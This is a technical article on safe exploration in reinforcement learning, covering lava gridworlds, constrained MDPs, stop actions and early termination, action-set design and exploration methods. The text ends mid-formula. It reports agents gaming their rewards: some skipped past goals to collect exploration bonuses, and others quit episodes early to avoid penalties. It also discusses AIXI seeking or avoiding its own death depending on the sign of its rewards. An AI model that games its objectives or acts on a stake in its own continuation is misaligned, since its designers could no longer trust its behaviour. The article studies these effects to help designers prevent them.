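# Exploration and action selection in safe reinforcement learning

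## What it means to explore safely

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games and board games, controllers for robots and, more recently, large language models. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to try them, and some do harm. Safe exploration is the study of how to limit or prevent that harm while the agent is learning.

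### A grid with one lava cell

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the middle cell of the bottom row is lava. The agent scores +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on the lava, and 0 for every other step, as in the experiments in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), which also used five-by-five grids with one lava cell and one goal. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, steps on the lava, or has taken 50 steps.

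The agent's position is the *state*, and its *actions* are the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The score for a single step is the *reward*, and one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

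$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that a discount of γ amounts to assuming a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the shortest safe route (up one row, four cells right, down again) takes six moves and has a return of 0.951. An eight-move route one row further from the lava has a return of 0.932.

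A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In the cell directly above the lava, moving right has a Q-value of 0.98 if the agent then heads straight for the goal; moving down has a Q-value of −1. The agent does not know these numbers at the start. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, estimates them by nudging the old estimate after each step towards the reward just received plus the best value available from the next state s′, with η as the size of the nudge:

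$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The maximum in that formula makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, meaning that it learns about the best policy it can find, whatever policy produced the data. An *on-policy* method learns about the policy the agent is following. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next.

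This difference affects how often the agent falls into the lava. Suppose the agent takes its best-looking action nine times in ten and a uniformly random one otherwise. Each time it passes above the lava, it has one chance in forty of stepping down. That risk lowers expected return by about 0.05, while the eight-move detour lowers it by about 0.02, so Sarsa comes to favour the detour. Q-learning leaves future random moves out of its estimates and settles on the six-move route, where the agent falls on average once in every forty passes for as long as the random moves continue. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, designed a grid around the same contrast. Drinking from a flask of whisky on the way to some gold raises the agent's rate of random actions to 0.9. They argue that Q-learning will underestimate the damage, because its estimates still assume the agent will walk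 straight to the gold, while Sarsa will learn to avoid the flask.

Off-policy methods can also learn from old data. A *replay buffer* stores past steps, each as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the learner samples from it to train. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the replay buffer to work by Lin in 1992 and say it is usually used with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. If the buffer holds only one step, the method reduces to classic Q-learning. With a larger buffer, the learner can use one fall into the lava for many updates. Because the stored actions come from earlier policies, *Reinforcement learning* (2024) ties replay to off-policy methods.

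*Policy gradient* methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy π and J(θ) for its expected return, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G_0 \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The method makes every action in a good episode more probable and every action in a bad one less probable. An episode that ends in lava therefore lowers the probability of all its moves, including the harmless ones, and it takes many episodes to identify which move was at fault. Most current versions add a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward, to reduce this noise.

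### Why trial implies error

Suppose the agent's first successful route takes twelve moves along the top of the grid. Those moves now have the highest estimated values, so an agent that always chose the highest-valued action would repeat them forever. To find the six-move route, it has to try moves that it currently estimates to be worse. Textbooks call the choice between repeating the best-known actions and trying others the exploration–exploitation tradeoff.

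The method cannot distinguish a low-ranked move that leads to a shortcut from one that leads into lava. When the agent first stands to the left of the lava, it has no data on moving right, which is also the direction of the goal. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, an agent that learns no model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. Similarly, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge ill-posed because no one can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the environment behaves. Their method assumes a rough model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe in every environment the model allows.

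The knowledge an agent needs to explore safely can come from a simulator, demonstrations, a hand-written rule or a model of the physics. It can also be general knowledge of the world, as recent tests with language models show. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the grids of Leike and colleagues, with no description of the goals, rewards or dangers. On an island grid where the hazard is water, all four came close to the maximum score with no training on the task. On a grid with a gap through a lava lake, where the layout shifts, all four averaged below zero against a maximum of about 40. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini wrongly inferred that it was in line with the gap and moved up into the lava. An agent with general knowledge that lava is dangerous doesn't have to learn this by entering it, but it still has to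 work out where the lava is.

### A safe result and a safe run

Q-learning on the grid learns a policy that never touches the lava once the random moves are turned off, but ten thousand training episodes along that six-move route would include roughly 250 falls. This is a success if the designer wanted only the final policy to be safe, but not if every policy used during training had to be safe too. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this distinction as the essential difference between safe reinforcement learning and safe exploration. Leike and colleagues used the stricter goal in their island grid, where a robot that breaks in water receives its distance from the nearest water at each step and has to keep that distance above zero, even while learning.

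The literature often uses "safe" both for agents that stay safe during training and for agents that are safe only once trained. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by when the safety guarantee applies, and many well-known ones encourage safety during training but aim to reach the required level only after it has converged. In the *CRAX* (2026) benchmark, every method tested noticeably exceeded its safety limit during training on two navigation tasks, Point Push and Point Circle, because the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

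For an agent that learns entirely in a simulator, the weaker goal is often the right one. Simulated lava does no harm, and banning it during training may only slow learning. The stricter goal matters when the agent learns in the real world, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, includes fine-tuning a policy first trained in simulation. A safe training run does not guarantee a safe policy. If a human supervisor blocks every step into the lava, no accidents happen during training, but the policy may still walk into the lava once the supervisor leaves.

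### Three strengths of requirement

A *hazard* is a state or action that the designer wants the agent to avoid, during training as well as after it. The mildest way to express this is a penalty in the reward. Let the *cost* c be a number, kept apart from the reward, that records harm at each step: 1 on the lava, 0 elsewhere. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]$$

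The −1 for lava in the grid is a penalty of this type, with λ = 1. Wachi and colleagues show that the expression splits into the ordinary expected return and λ times the expected cost, so any standard algorithm can handle it. But a penalty only discourages falls and doesn't limit how often they happen. Suppose the floor above the lava is slippery, and the agent slides in with some probability each time it crosses. With λ = 1, the six-move route beats the detour if that probability is below about 1 per cent. With λ = 10, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. A designer who knows how many falls are acceptable has to guess the λ that produces that number.

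A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, lets the designer state the number directly. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: the cost function c and a *cost budget* d, the largest expected total cost that a policy may have. In the notation of Vignola and colleagues, for an episode of T steps, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\, J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

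where J_r is the expected total reward. On the grid, where lava ends the episode, total cost is either 0 or 1, and a budget of 0.01 permits one fall in a hundred episodes.

The strictest of the three forms concerns whole episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a requirement that the agent remain in a safe set of states C at every step with probability at least 1 − δ:

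$$\Pr_\pi\big(s_t \in C \ \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

They stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The two coincide on the lava grid only because a fall ends the episode. If the lava were hot ash on which the agent could stand, a policy that entered the ash in one episode out of a hundred and stayed for twenty steps would be safe with probability 0.99 but have an expected cost of 0.2. A policy that touched the ash for one step in every tenth episode would have half that expected cost but ten times the probability of a *violation*, a breach of the safety constraint. However, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ also limits the probability of a violation to δ, because the probability of any unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. This approach requires some extra caution. Setting δ to zero demands perfect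 safety, and Wachi and colleagues observe that such constraints usually lower the reward.

Both constraints can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy used during learning. For the CMDP, safety during learning means that J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy π_n of every episode n, including the first, when the agent knows least. Even if each episode independently has a 99 per cent chance of being free of violations, a run of a hundred episodes has only a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

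A *catastrophe* is a hazard that is unacceptable even once. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a car that is learning to drive, which may drive slowly but must not hit a pedestrian, even in its first minute. Penalties are unsuitable for catastrophes because the agent has to incur a penalty to learn from it. An expected-cost budget above zero is also unsuitable because it allows some chance of a catastrophe.

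### How late a catastrophe can still be averted

On the plain grid, only three moves lead into the lava, one from each neighbouring cell, and replacing any of them at the last moment prevents the fall. Saunders and colleagues call catastrophes of this kind locally avoidable. In their example, from the video game Pong, the agent's paddle is forbidden to enter the bottom of the screen, and it can always turn back just before it gets there. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because no move can prevent the loss by the time the ball slips past, and the error that made it inevitable may have occurred hundreds of frames earlier.

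Putting ice on the cell to the left of the lava turns the first kind into the second, because an agent that steps onto that cell from the start slides into the lava whatever it does next. The icy cell is now a *danger state*, a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps, and the agent's last chance to avoid the lava is before it enters that cell. Yang and colleagues formalize this idea with a feasible zone, a set of state–action pairs that satisfy the constraint now and from which every possible next state still has a permitted action in the set. On the grid without ice, the largest such zone excludes three moves. Adding the ice also excludes the step from the start onto the icy cell, although that step ends one cell short of the lava.

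A locally avoidable catastrophe can be prevented by checking each action just before it takes effect, and the person or program doing the checking needs no skill at the task. Saunders and colleagues confined their experiments to such catastrophes for that reason. When a catastrophe can only be avoided by acting earlier, the safeguard has to predict it, using a model of the environment or a learned estimate of future cost, and errors in those predictions become another source of accidents.

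### The framing in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and groups them by where the design went wrong. The objective may be wrong, or it may be right but impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration belongs to a third group, in which the objective is correct and the harm comes from the learning process itself. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

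Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy, used on the grid above, occasionally makes random moves and can enter the lava by chance. R-max treats anything untried as good, so it would steer the agent toward the lava. Engineers usually hard-coded an escape, such as making a helicopter gain height whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. Their intuition was that a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

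"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists six approaches to safe exploration: objectives that weigh rare disasters more heavily, human demonstrations, exploration in simulation, free exploration inside a region known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy that can recover from a bad move, and oversight by people. A decade later, the list still covers most of the field, but it doesn't indicate which approach to try first.

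### The order of decisions

In practice, a designer makes these choices in a rough order, and each one narrows the next. Before training, the designer chooses the *action set*, the list or range of actions open to the agent. Removing the downward move above the lava rules out that fall without impairing learning, whereas adding a stop action, which lets the agent end the episode itself, can have side effects. The designer next chooses the *exploration distribution*, the probabilities with which the agent picks among those actions while it learns. The one-in-forty chance of stepping down resulted from that choice. The designer then adds the hazard to the training objective as a penalty, a budget or a limit on probability.

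Other decisions depend on how the run goes. An agent that learns to avoid the lava stops collecting data about it, and its network may lose what it had learned, a problem called forgetting. If violations continue, the designer can add a filter between agent and environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The filter must look far enough ahead to act while a catastrophe can still be avoided. If even one violation is intolerable, the filter has to work from the first step, or training has to start from a policy already known to be safe and gradually widen its range. The designer also has to decide before training how to count harm over the whole run, even though the count is used last, because unrecorded falls cannot be reconstructed from the final policy.

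## Choosing the action set, and how it can end episodes early

Unlike the agent on the lava grid, a robot that has to find a chair in an unfamiliar house usually has an action for ending the episode. When it chooses Done, the simulator ends the episode and checks whether a chair is in view and close by. Designers add a stop action because a robot in a real house gets no signal that it has arrived. Many language-model agents have one too, often called Submit. But an agent in training can choose Done by accident, and it can later learn to choose it for the wrong reasons. Both lead to *early termination*, where an episode ends before the task is done or time has run out.

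### How random stops shorten exploration

Song, Nguyen and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation*, trained agents to find household objects in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 rooms. The agent could move ahead by 25 centimetres, turn left or right, tilt its camera up or down, or choose Done. Suppose an untrained agent picks among these six actions with equal probability. If T is the length of the episode, the chance that the agent is still going after n steps is

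$$\Pr(T > n) = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

The average episode lasts six steps, and only about one in 9,000 lasts more than 50. On average, the agent takes five steps before Done, and one of them is a move ahead, so it travels 25 centimetres.

Such an agent learns almost nothing about the house beyond the spot where it starts. In tests by Song and colleagues, an agent that acted at random succeeded in 10.4 per cent of all episodes, but in only 0.6 per cent of those whose shortest solution took at least five steps. An agent like this will also meet few hazards, so a designer who counts collisions early in training may find hardly any. The count may then rise simply because the agent has learned to keep going.

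Removing harmless actions makes random selection end episodes more often. Without the two camera actions, Done would be one of four actions, the average episode would last four steps, and fewer than one episode in a million would reach 50 steps.

Learning can speed up even when episodes get shorter. In BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions, adding a Done action sped up training. One possible reason is that short episodes give the agent more fresh starts. A thousand steps make up 20 episodes of 50 steps, or about 167 episodes of six. The extra starts are useful if the goal is two moves away, but not if it is several rooms away, because every attempt then fails in the same place.

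### When quitting pays

Random stops become rarer if the agent learns that they are mistakes, and that depends on the rewards. Suppose each step costs 0.01, finding the object earns 5, and a wrong Done earns nothing. Quitting at once costs 0.01. Searching for 200 steps costs 2, so a search that succeeds with probability p is worth 5p − 2, which beats quitting only if p is above about 40 per cent. For a step penalty c, a search of N steps and a success reward R, the break-even probability is roughly

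$$p^* = \frac{cN}{R}$$

An untrained agent is far below 40 per cent. A policy gradient method therefore compares many episodes in which the agent stopped after six steps and lost 0.06 with a few in which it searched without success and lost 2, so it makes Done more probable. Episodes get shorter, and the agent has fewer chances to discover that searching can succeed.

Discounting makes quitting even more attractive. With γ = 0.99, a success on the 200th step is worth 0.68 at the start of the episode, while the step penalties add up to 0.87, so the search has a negative return even if it is certain to succeed. Under these rewards, a search that takes more than about 180 steps is not worth starting.

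Song and colleagues describe this trap as a local maximum in which the agent ends the episode early to avoid the step penalty, but they rely on earlier work for the claim and do not measure how often it happens. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*. They trained agents to find objects in scans of real buildings, giving each agent 500 steps in which to stop within a metre of the object. At first, an agent earned 2.5 for success, lost 0.0001 per step, and received a bonus for entering each new part of the building. For the last fifth of training, some agents switched to a policy that learned from the success reward alone. The researchers labelled the failures in 300 validation episodes by hand, 125 for an agent trained on the full reward and 151 for one that had switched. Quitting early was a new and dominant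 failure in the agent that had switched.

This agent received only a success reward, so stopping early did not save it from a step penalty. A wrong stop and a failed search both earned zero, and any search with some chance of success was worth more. The problem was the critic, whose estimates of future reward fell towards zero on hard episodes and sometimes, through estimation error, below it. Stopping, which was worth exactly zero, then looked better than continuing. A higher discount factor might help, since at γ = 0.99 a success 300 steps away is worth only 0.12 and a small error can outweigh it.

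Before the switch, the agents tended to make the opposite mistake. Some saw the object, approached it and walked past, apparently to collect more exploration bonuses. At the start of an episode, reaching a new area earned a bonus of 0.25, equal to the penalty for 2,500 steps. Removing the bonus made routes more efficient but reduced the success rate from 30.8 to 26.6 per cent.

Ye and colleagues also compared agents with four and six actions, but this comparison doesn't test whether a larger action set reduces quitting. Both sets include Stop, and the larger set adds only looking up and looking down. The researchers labelled failures only for six-action agents, so their results don't show whether four-action agents quit more often.

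### Giving the stopping decision to a separate model

A designer can separate the decision to stop from the policy that chooses moves. In *Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) considered both an extra stop action and a separate termination checker for an agent that had to find a given type of room in a simulated house. They report that the checker worked much better, but they give no figures for the stop action. Their checker was a room classifier that had to be at least 90 per cent confident for three consecutive steps.

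Even with the checker, the best agent's success rate fell from 41.1 per cent when the simulator ended each episode on arrival to 17.3 per cent when the agent had to end episodes itself. The success rate of an agent that moved at random fell from 13.0 to 1.8 per cent, which suggests that many of the successes with automatic ending came from wandering into the right room by chance. Wu and colleagues do not report separately how often agents stopped in the wrong room and how often they failed to stop in the right one.

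Song and colleagues kept the Done action and added a second model, called a judge. They trained it on steps where the agent had chosen Done with the target in view, using the reward to label each stop as right or wrong. During testing, the agent stopped at once if the policy's probability of Done and the judge's confidence added up to at least 1.5. Otherwise the judge could remove Done from the available actions for that step to prevent a hasty stop. Overall success rose from 65.3 to 71.4 per cent, and success on the longer episodes rose from 50.0 to 57.9 per cent. Living rooms improved most, from 50.0 to 75.6 per cent. In bathrooms, where distances are short, success fell from 82.4 to 63.2 per cent, so the judge can apparently hinder the agent in small rooms.

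Imitation learning, in which the agent copies demonstrated routes, tends to cause the opposite problem. Each demonstration contains many moves and only one stop, so the agent sees few examples of stopping. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, studied agents that followed written directions through street-level photographs of New York. They gave the stop decision its own branch of the network and made errors on stops count for more in training. Task completion on the test set rose from 14.13 to 16.68 per cent. Without the extra weight on stop errors, completion on the development set fell from 19.48 to 12.65 per cent, below the original agent's 15.33 per cent.

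Xiang and colleagues then replaced the agent's directions and its stop decisions, one at a time, with perfect ones. The agent completed 30.63 per cent of the development tasks with perfect directions and 61.04 per cent with perfect stops. Its own steering therefore took it to the destination in most episodes, but it usually failed to end the episode there. Xiang and colleagues point out that an agent can often correct a wrong turn later but cannot undo a wrong stop.

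### Premature stops in 2026 systems

Newer systems still have this weakness. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to follow route descriptions through simulated buildings. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal. In the training run they analysed most closely, the agent succeeded in 53.6 per cent of 1,839 test episodes. It stopped more than five metres from the goal in 32.9 per cent of all episodes, or 71 per cent of its failures.

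That 71 per cent overstates the role of premature stops, because an agent that took the wrong corridor will also stop far from the goal. When Karim and colleagues kept the agent's navigation but let it stop only within 1.5 metres of the goal, success rose to 72.5 per cent, so better stopping alone would have prevented about 41 per cent of the failures. In some of those failures, the agent had passed the goal without stopping properly. With its own stop decisions, the agent came within three metres of the goal at some point in 62.2 per cent of episodes. In at least 10.3 per cent of all episodes, then, the agent must have stopped before reaching the goal when it would have succeeded by continuing. By this estimate, premature stops caused between 22 and 41 per cent of the failures.

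The agent often seems to have been wrong about where it was when it made these stops. Step penalties cannot explain them, because Karim and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations and corrections, without a reward. A low confidence threshold for stopping does not explain them on its own either, since success stayed between 51.6 and 53.3 per cent at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

Where a reward is available, the designer can charge for wrong stops. If a wrong stop costs F, the break-even probability in the earlier example becomes

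$$p^* = \frac{cN - F}{R}$$

If the penalty F for a wrong stop equals the total step penalty over a full-length episode, the agent has no incentive to quit early. With a penalty of 0.01 per step and a limit of 500 steps, F = 5. Nearly every stop is wrong early in training, so if F is large, the agent may learn to avoid stopping altogether without ever having stopped in the right place.

*WNM-3D* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used penalties of this kind in the last stage of training, after the system had learned from demonstrations and corrections. A correct stop received a reward of 0.15, and a wrong one received a penalty of between 0.75 and 1.00, depending on the distance to the goal. Considering only these values, stopping is worthwhile only when the agent is at least 83 per cent sure that it is in the right place. In unfamiliar environments, success rose from 49.7 to 53.5 per cent,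 although the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal area at any point fell from 62.8 to 62.2 per cent. The improvement therefore came from stopping in the right place more often. The same training stage also rewarded progress and punished collisions, so the stop penalties may not explain all of the improvement. *WNM-3D* does not report what share of the remaining failures came from early stops.

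An episode can also end without an explicit stop action. Their system plans eight small movements at a time and ends the episode if those movements add up to less than 15 centimetres, so such a plan has the same effect as Done.

### The sign of the reward

Quitting is one case of a more general effect. In most reinforcement learning code, a terminal state has a value of zero because no rewards follow it. Ending the episode is therefore attractive when the agent expects negative rewards and unattractive when it expects positive ones. Adding a constant k to the reward at every step changes the return of an episode of T steps by

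$$k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If every episode has the same length, this amount is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. If the agent can influence the episode length T, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

On the lava grid, this can make the lava attractive. Suppose the designer adds a Done action and a small reward or penalty for every step, and keeps +1 for the goal, −1 for the lava and the limit of 50 steps. Without discounting, four simple policies have these returns:

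| Policy | −0.03 per step | −0.01 per step | +0.03 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the six-move safe route | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Choose Done at once | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Walk straight into the lava | −1.06 | −1.02 | −0.94 |
| Wander until time runs out | −1.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

With a penalty of 0.03 per step, an agent that cannot find the goal does better by entering the lava than by wandering. Choosing Done is better still, but if the designer removes that action to prevent quitting, the lava becomes the agent's best remaining way to end the episode. With a penalty of 0.01, wandering is better than entering the lava. With a bonus of 0.03 per step, the agent avoids the lava but has a reason to delay reaching the goal. The same problem can arise when a designer ends the episode at every violation, a technique that belongs with the training objective.

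Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or human preferences. Their two EarlyTerm tasks have three states. The agent can alternate between the first two until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep alternating in the +1 task and end the episode immediately in the −1 task. An algorithm that always learns negative rewards will end the episode early in both. Its bias gives it a perfect score on the −1 task, so only the +1 task reveals the problem.

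Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) reached a similar conclusion about a much more powerful agent in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It can't be built, but it is useful for proofs. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than one, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it will die. Death brings a reward of zero forever. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome and the agent tries to preserve itself. If the designer shifts the same rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the ranking of all other outcomes stays the same, but death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it.

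They also proved that the agent becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives. This is a concern for safe exploration when the hazard is the agent's own death, because the agent's experience never includes an example of it.

### What removing an action can cost

The simplest way to prevent a harmful action is to leave it out of the action set. On the lava grid, the designer could remove the move left, which the shortest safe route doesn't use. This would eliminate one of the three moves that lead into the lava. Removing the move down would eliminate another, but every safe route ends with that move, so the designer would have to block it only in the cell above the lava. That requires a filter that checks each state.

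Even the harmless removal makes the exploring agent step down into the lava more often, because each remaining move gets a larger share of the random choices. The rate rises from once in 40 passes to once in 30.

Game researchers often trim action sets to speed up learning. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) examines removing actions, dividing continuous controls into a few fixed settings, and merging combinations of buttons into single choices. In its video game experiments, removing the right actions and dividing up continuous controls could determine whether an agent learned at all. But the designer needs to know the game well enough to tell which actions the agent can do without.

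Newer methods try to find redundant actions automatically. In *No Prior Mask* (2024), Zhong, Yang and Zhao estimate which actions lead to nearly the same next states and filter out the duplicates. This reduces wasted exploration, but it is not a safety measure, because dangerous actions usually have distinctive effects and the filter will tend to keep them.

The effect of removing actions can be hard to predict, as Ye and colleagues' two action sets show. With perfect labels for the objects in view, the six-action agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of a sample of validation episodes and the four-action agent in 43.3 per cent. With labels from an imperfect vision network, the six-action agent did worse on the full validation set, succeeding in 30.8 per cent of episodes against 34.4 per cent for the four-action agent. The larger action set had let the agent develop a habit of walking with its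 camera pointed at the floor, where the vision network performed badly. After further training with the imperfect labels, the two agents were about level, at 34.6 per cent with six actions and 33.1 per cent with four.

The form of an action matters as well as the number of actions. Karim and colleagues had the same trained model either pick a point in the camera image to walk towards or give a direction relative to its body, which could also be behind it. More than half of the test routes began over 90 degrees away from where the agent was facing. No point in the image can represent such a route, so with image points the agent had to turn and look again. The success rate was 39.7 per cent with image points and 53.6 per cent with directions.

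But a well-chosen restriction can help. Xiang and colleagues let their agent choose a direction only at intersections and had it go straight everywhere else. Few routes through a city require a turn in the middle of a block, so this rarely excludes a move the agent needs. The restriction raised task completion on the development set from 15.18 to 19.48 per cent.

### A stop action for emergencies

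Some safety methods depend on the agent being able to stop. One is the MASE algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023). At each step, MASE estimates the safety cost of every action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and allows only actions whose total is below the limit. If the agent reaches a state where no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. MASE also penalizes the step that led there, so the policy learns to avoid such states before any violation occurs.

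An agent uses Done to claim that the task is complete, and an emergency stop when it has no action it can trust. MASE keeps its safety guarantee only if the emergency stop is available and safe wherever the agent may need it. This assumption is reasonable for a slow warehouse robot that can cut power to its wheels, doubtful for a car in the fast lane, and false for a drone in flight. On the icy version of the lava grid, the agent would have to stop before stepping on the ice.

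The penalty for an emergency stop should be calculated the same way as the penalty for a wrong Done. If it is too small, the policy can learn to steer into uncertain states because a reset loses less reward than finishing the task. If it is larger than the penalty for the catastrophe, the reward does not favor stopping over the catastrophe. On the lava grid with a step penalty of 0.01, reaching the time limit loses 0.50 and entering the lava loses about 1, so a stop penalty of 0.70 would fall between them. With a step penalty of 0.03, no such value exists, because reaching the time limit already loses more than entering the lava.

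### Checks before training

Most of these problems are visible before the agent has learned anything. The designer can start by listing every event that ends an episode, including implicit ones such as a plan with almost no movement, along with the reward for each. Time limits need particular care because, if the learning code treats a timeout as a true terminal state, it assigns zero value to everything that would have followed and brings back the bias of the EarlyTerm tasks.

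The next check is to run the untrained agent for about a thousand episodes and record how long they last and why they end. If it chooses among six equally likely actions and one is Done, about half the episodes will end within four steps. If the task needs 50 steps, the designer can start the network with a lower score for Done. With a softmax output, a score 2.3 below the other five gives Done a probability of about 2 per cent and an average episode of about 50 steps. The trial also gives a rough success rate to compare with the break-even probability. If quitting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 40 per cent, and the untrained agent succeeds in 1 per cent of episodes, the rewards need to change before training starts.

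The designer can then test the rewards with a few hand-written policies, as in the table for the lava grid. One should complete the task safely, one stop at once, one wander until time runs out, and one go straight to the hazard. The designer computes their returns with the training discount factor, because a ranking that looks right without discounting can reverse at γ = 0.99. The safe policy should have the highest return, and the policy that goes straight to the hazard should have the lowest.

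If the designer has removed or redesigned any actions, a scripted controller with perfect information can show whether the task is still possible. When Karim and colleagues gave their controller the correct directions and stops, it succeeded in 99.7 per cent of episodes, so they could attribute nearly all the remaining failures to the model's predictions. The designer should also log whether the agent ever reached the goal, separately from whether it stopped there, because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that cannot find the goal from one that walks past it.

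## Choosing how exploratory actions are drawn

Once the action set is fixed, the designer has to decide how the agent picks from it while learning. Every exploration distribution gives some probability to actions the agent currently ranks low. The agent has never tried some of these actions, and it has tried others and found them to be bad. The amount of harm during training depends largely on how often the agent repeats the ones it found to be bad.

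### How often each method takes a bad action

*Epsilon-greedy* takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. If |A| is the number of actions, the resulting probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/|A| & \text{for the best-looking action} \\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{for every other action} \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.1, the agent takes any particular rejected action 2.5 per cent of the time if it has four actions and 5 per cent of the time if it has two. The section *Exploration and Exploitation* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook criticizes the method for treating all actions except the best one alike. For example, a step into lava is as likely as a slightly longer route to the goal. These rates are per decision, so an agent that acts more often makes more mistakes per second. An agent that chooses between two actions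 30 times a second will take the rejected one about 1.5 times a second.

These rates are minimums, because the agent can also prefer a bad action by mistake. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, moving right ends the episode with a reward of zero, while moving left leads to a state where every action has a widely varying reward that averages −0.1. Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high, so at first the agent strongly prefers to go left. This is called maximization bias. Even after long training, the agent goes left more often than the 5 per cent that random moves explain. Double Q-learning, which picks the best action with one set of estimates and values it with another, almost eliminates the problem. The bias matters for safety because it favours actions with variable outcomes, and dangerous actions often have variable outcomes.

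*Softmax* exploration makes the probability of an action depend on its Q-value and a temperature τ:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

At a temperature τ of 1, an action worth two points less than another is about 14 per cent as likely. In the cell above the lava on the five-by-five grid, moving right is worth 0.98, moving up or left 0.96, and moving down −1. With τ = 1, the agent moves down 4.5 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, it moves down about once in a billion decisions but still chooses fairly evenly among the three safe moves.

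That makes softmax attractive for hazards the agent already knows about. But before its first fall, the agent has no reason to rank moving down below the other moves, so it may move down a quarter of the time. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer divides all rewards by ten and leaves τ at 0.1, the agent goes back to stepping into the lava 4.5 per cent of the time.

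Policy gradient methods often use an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

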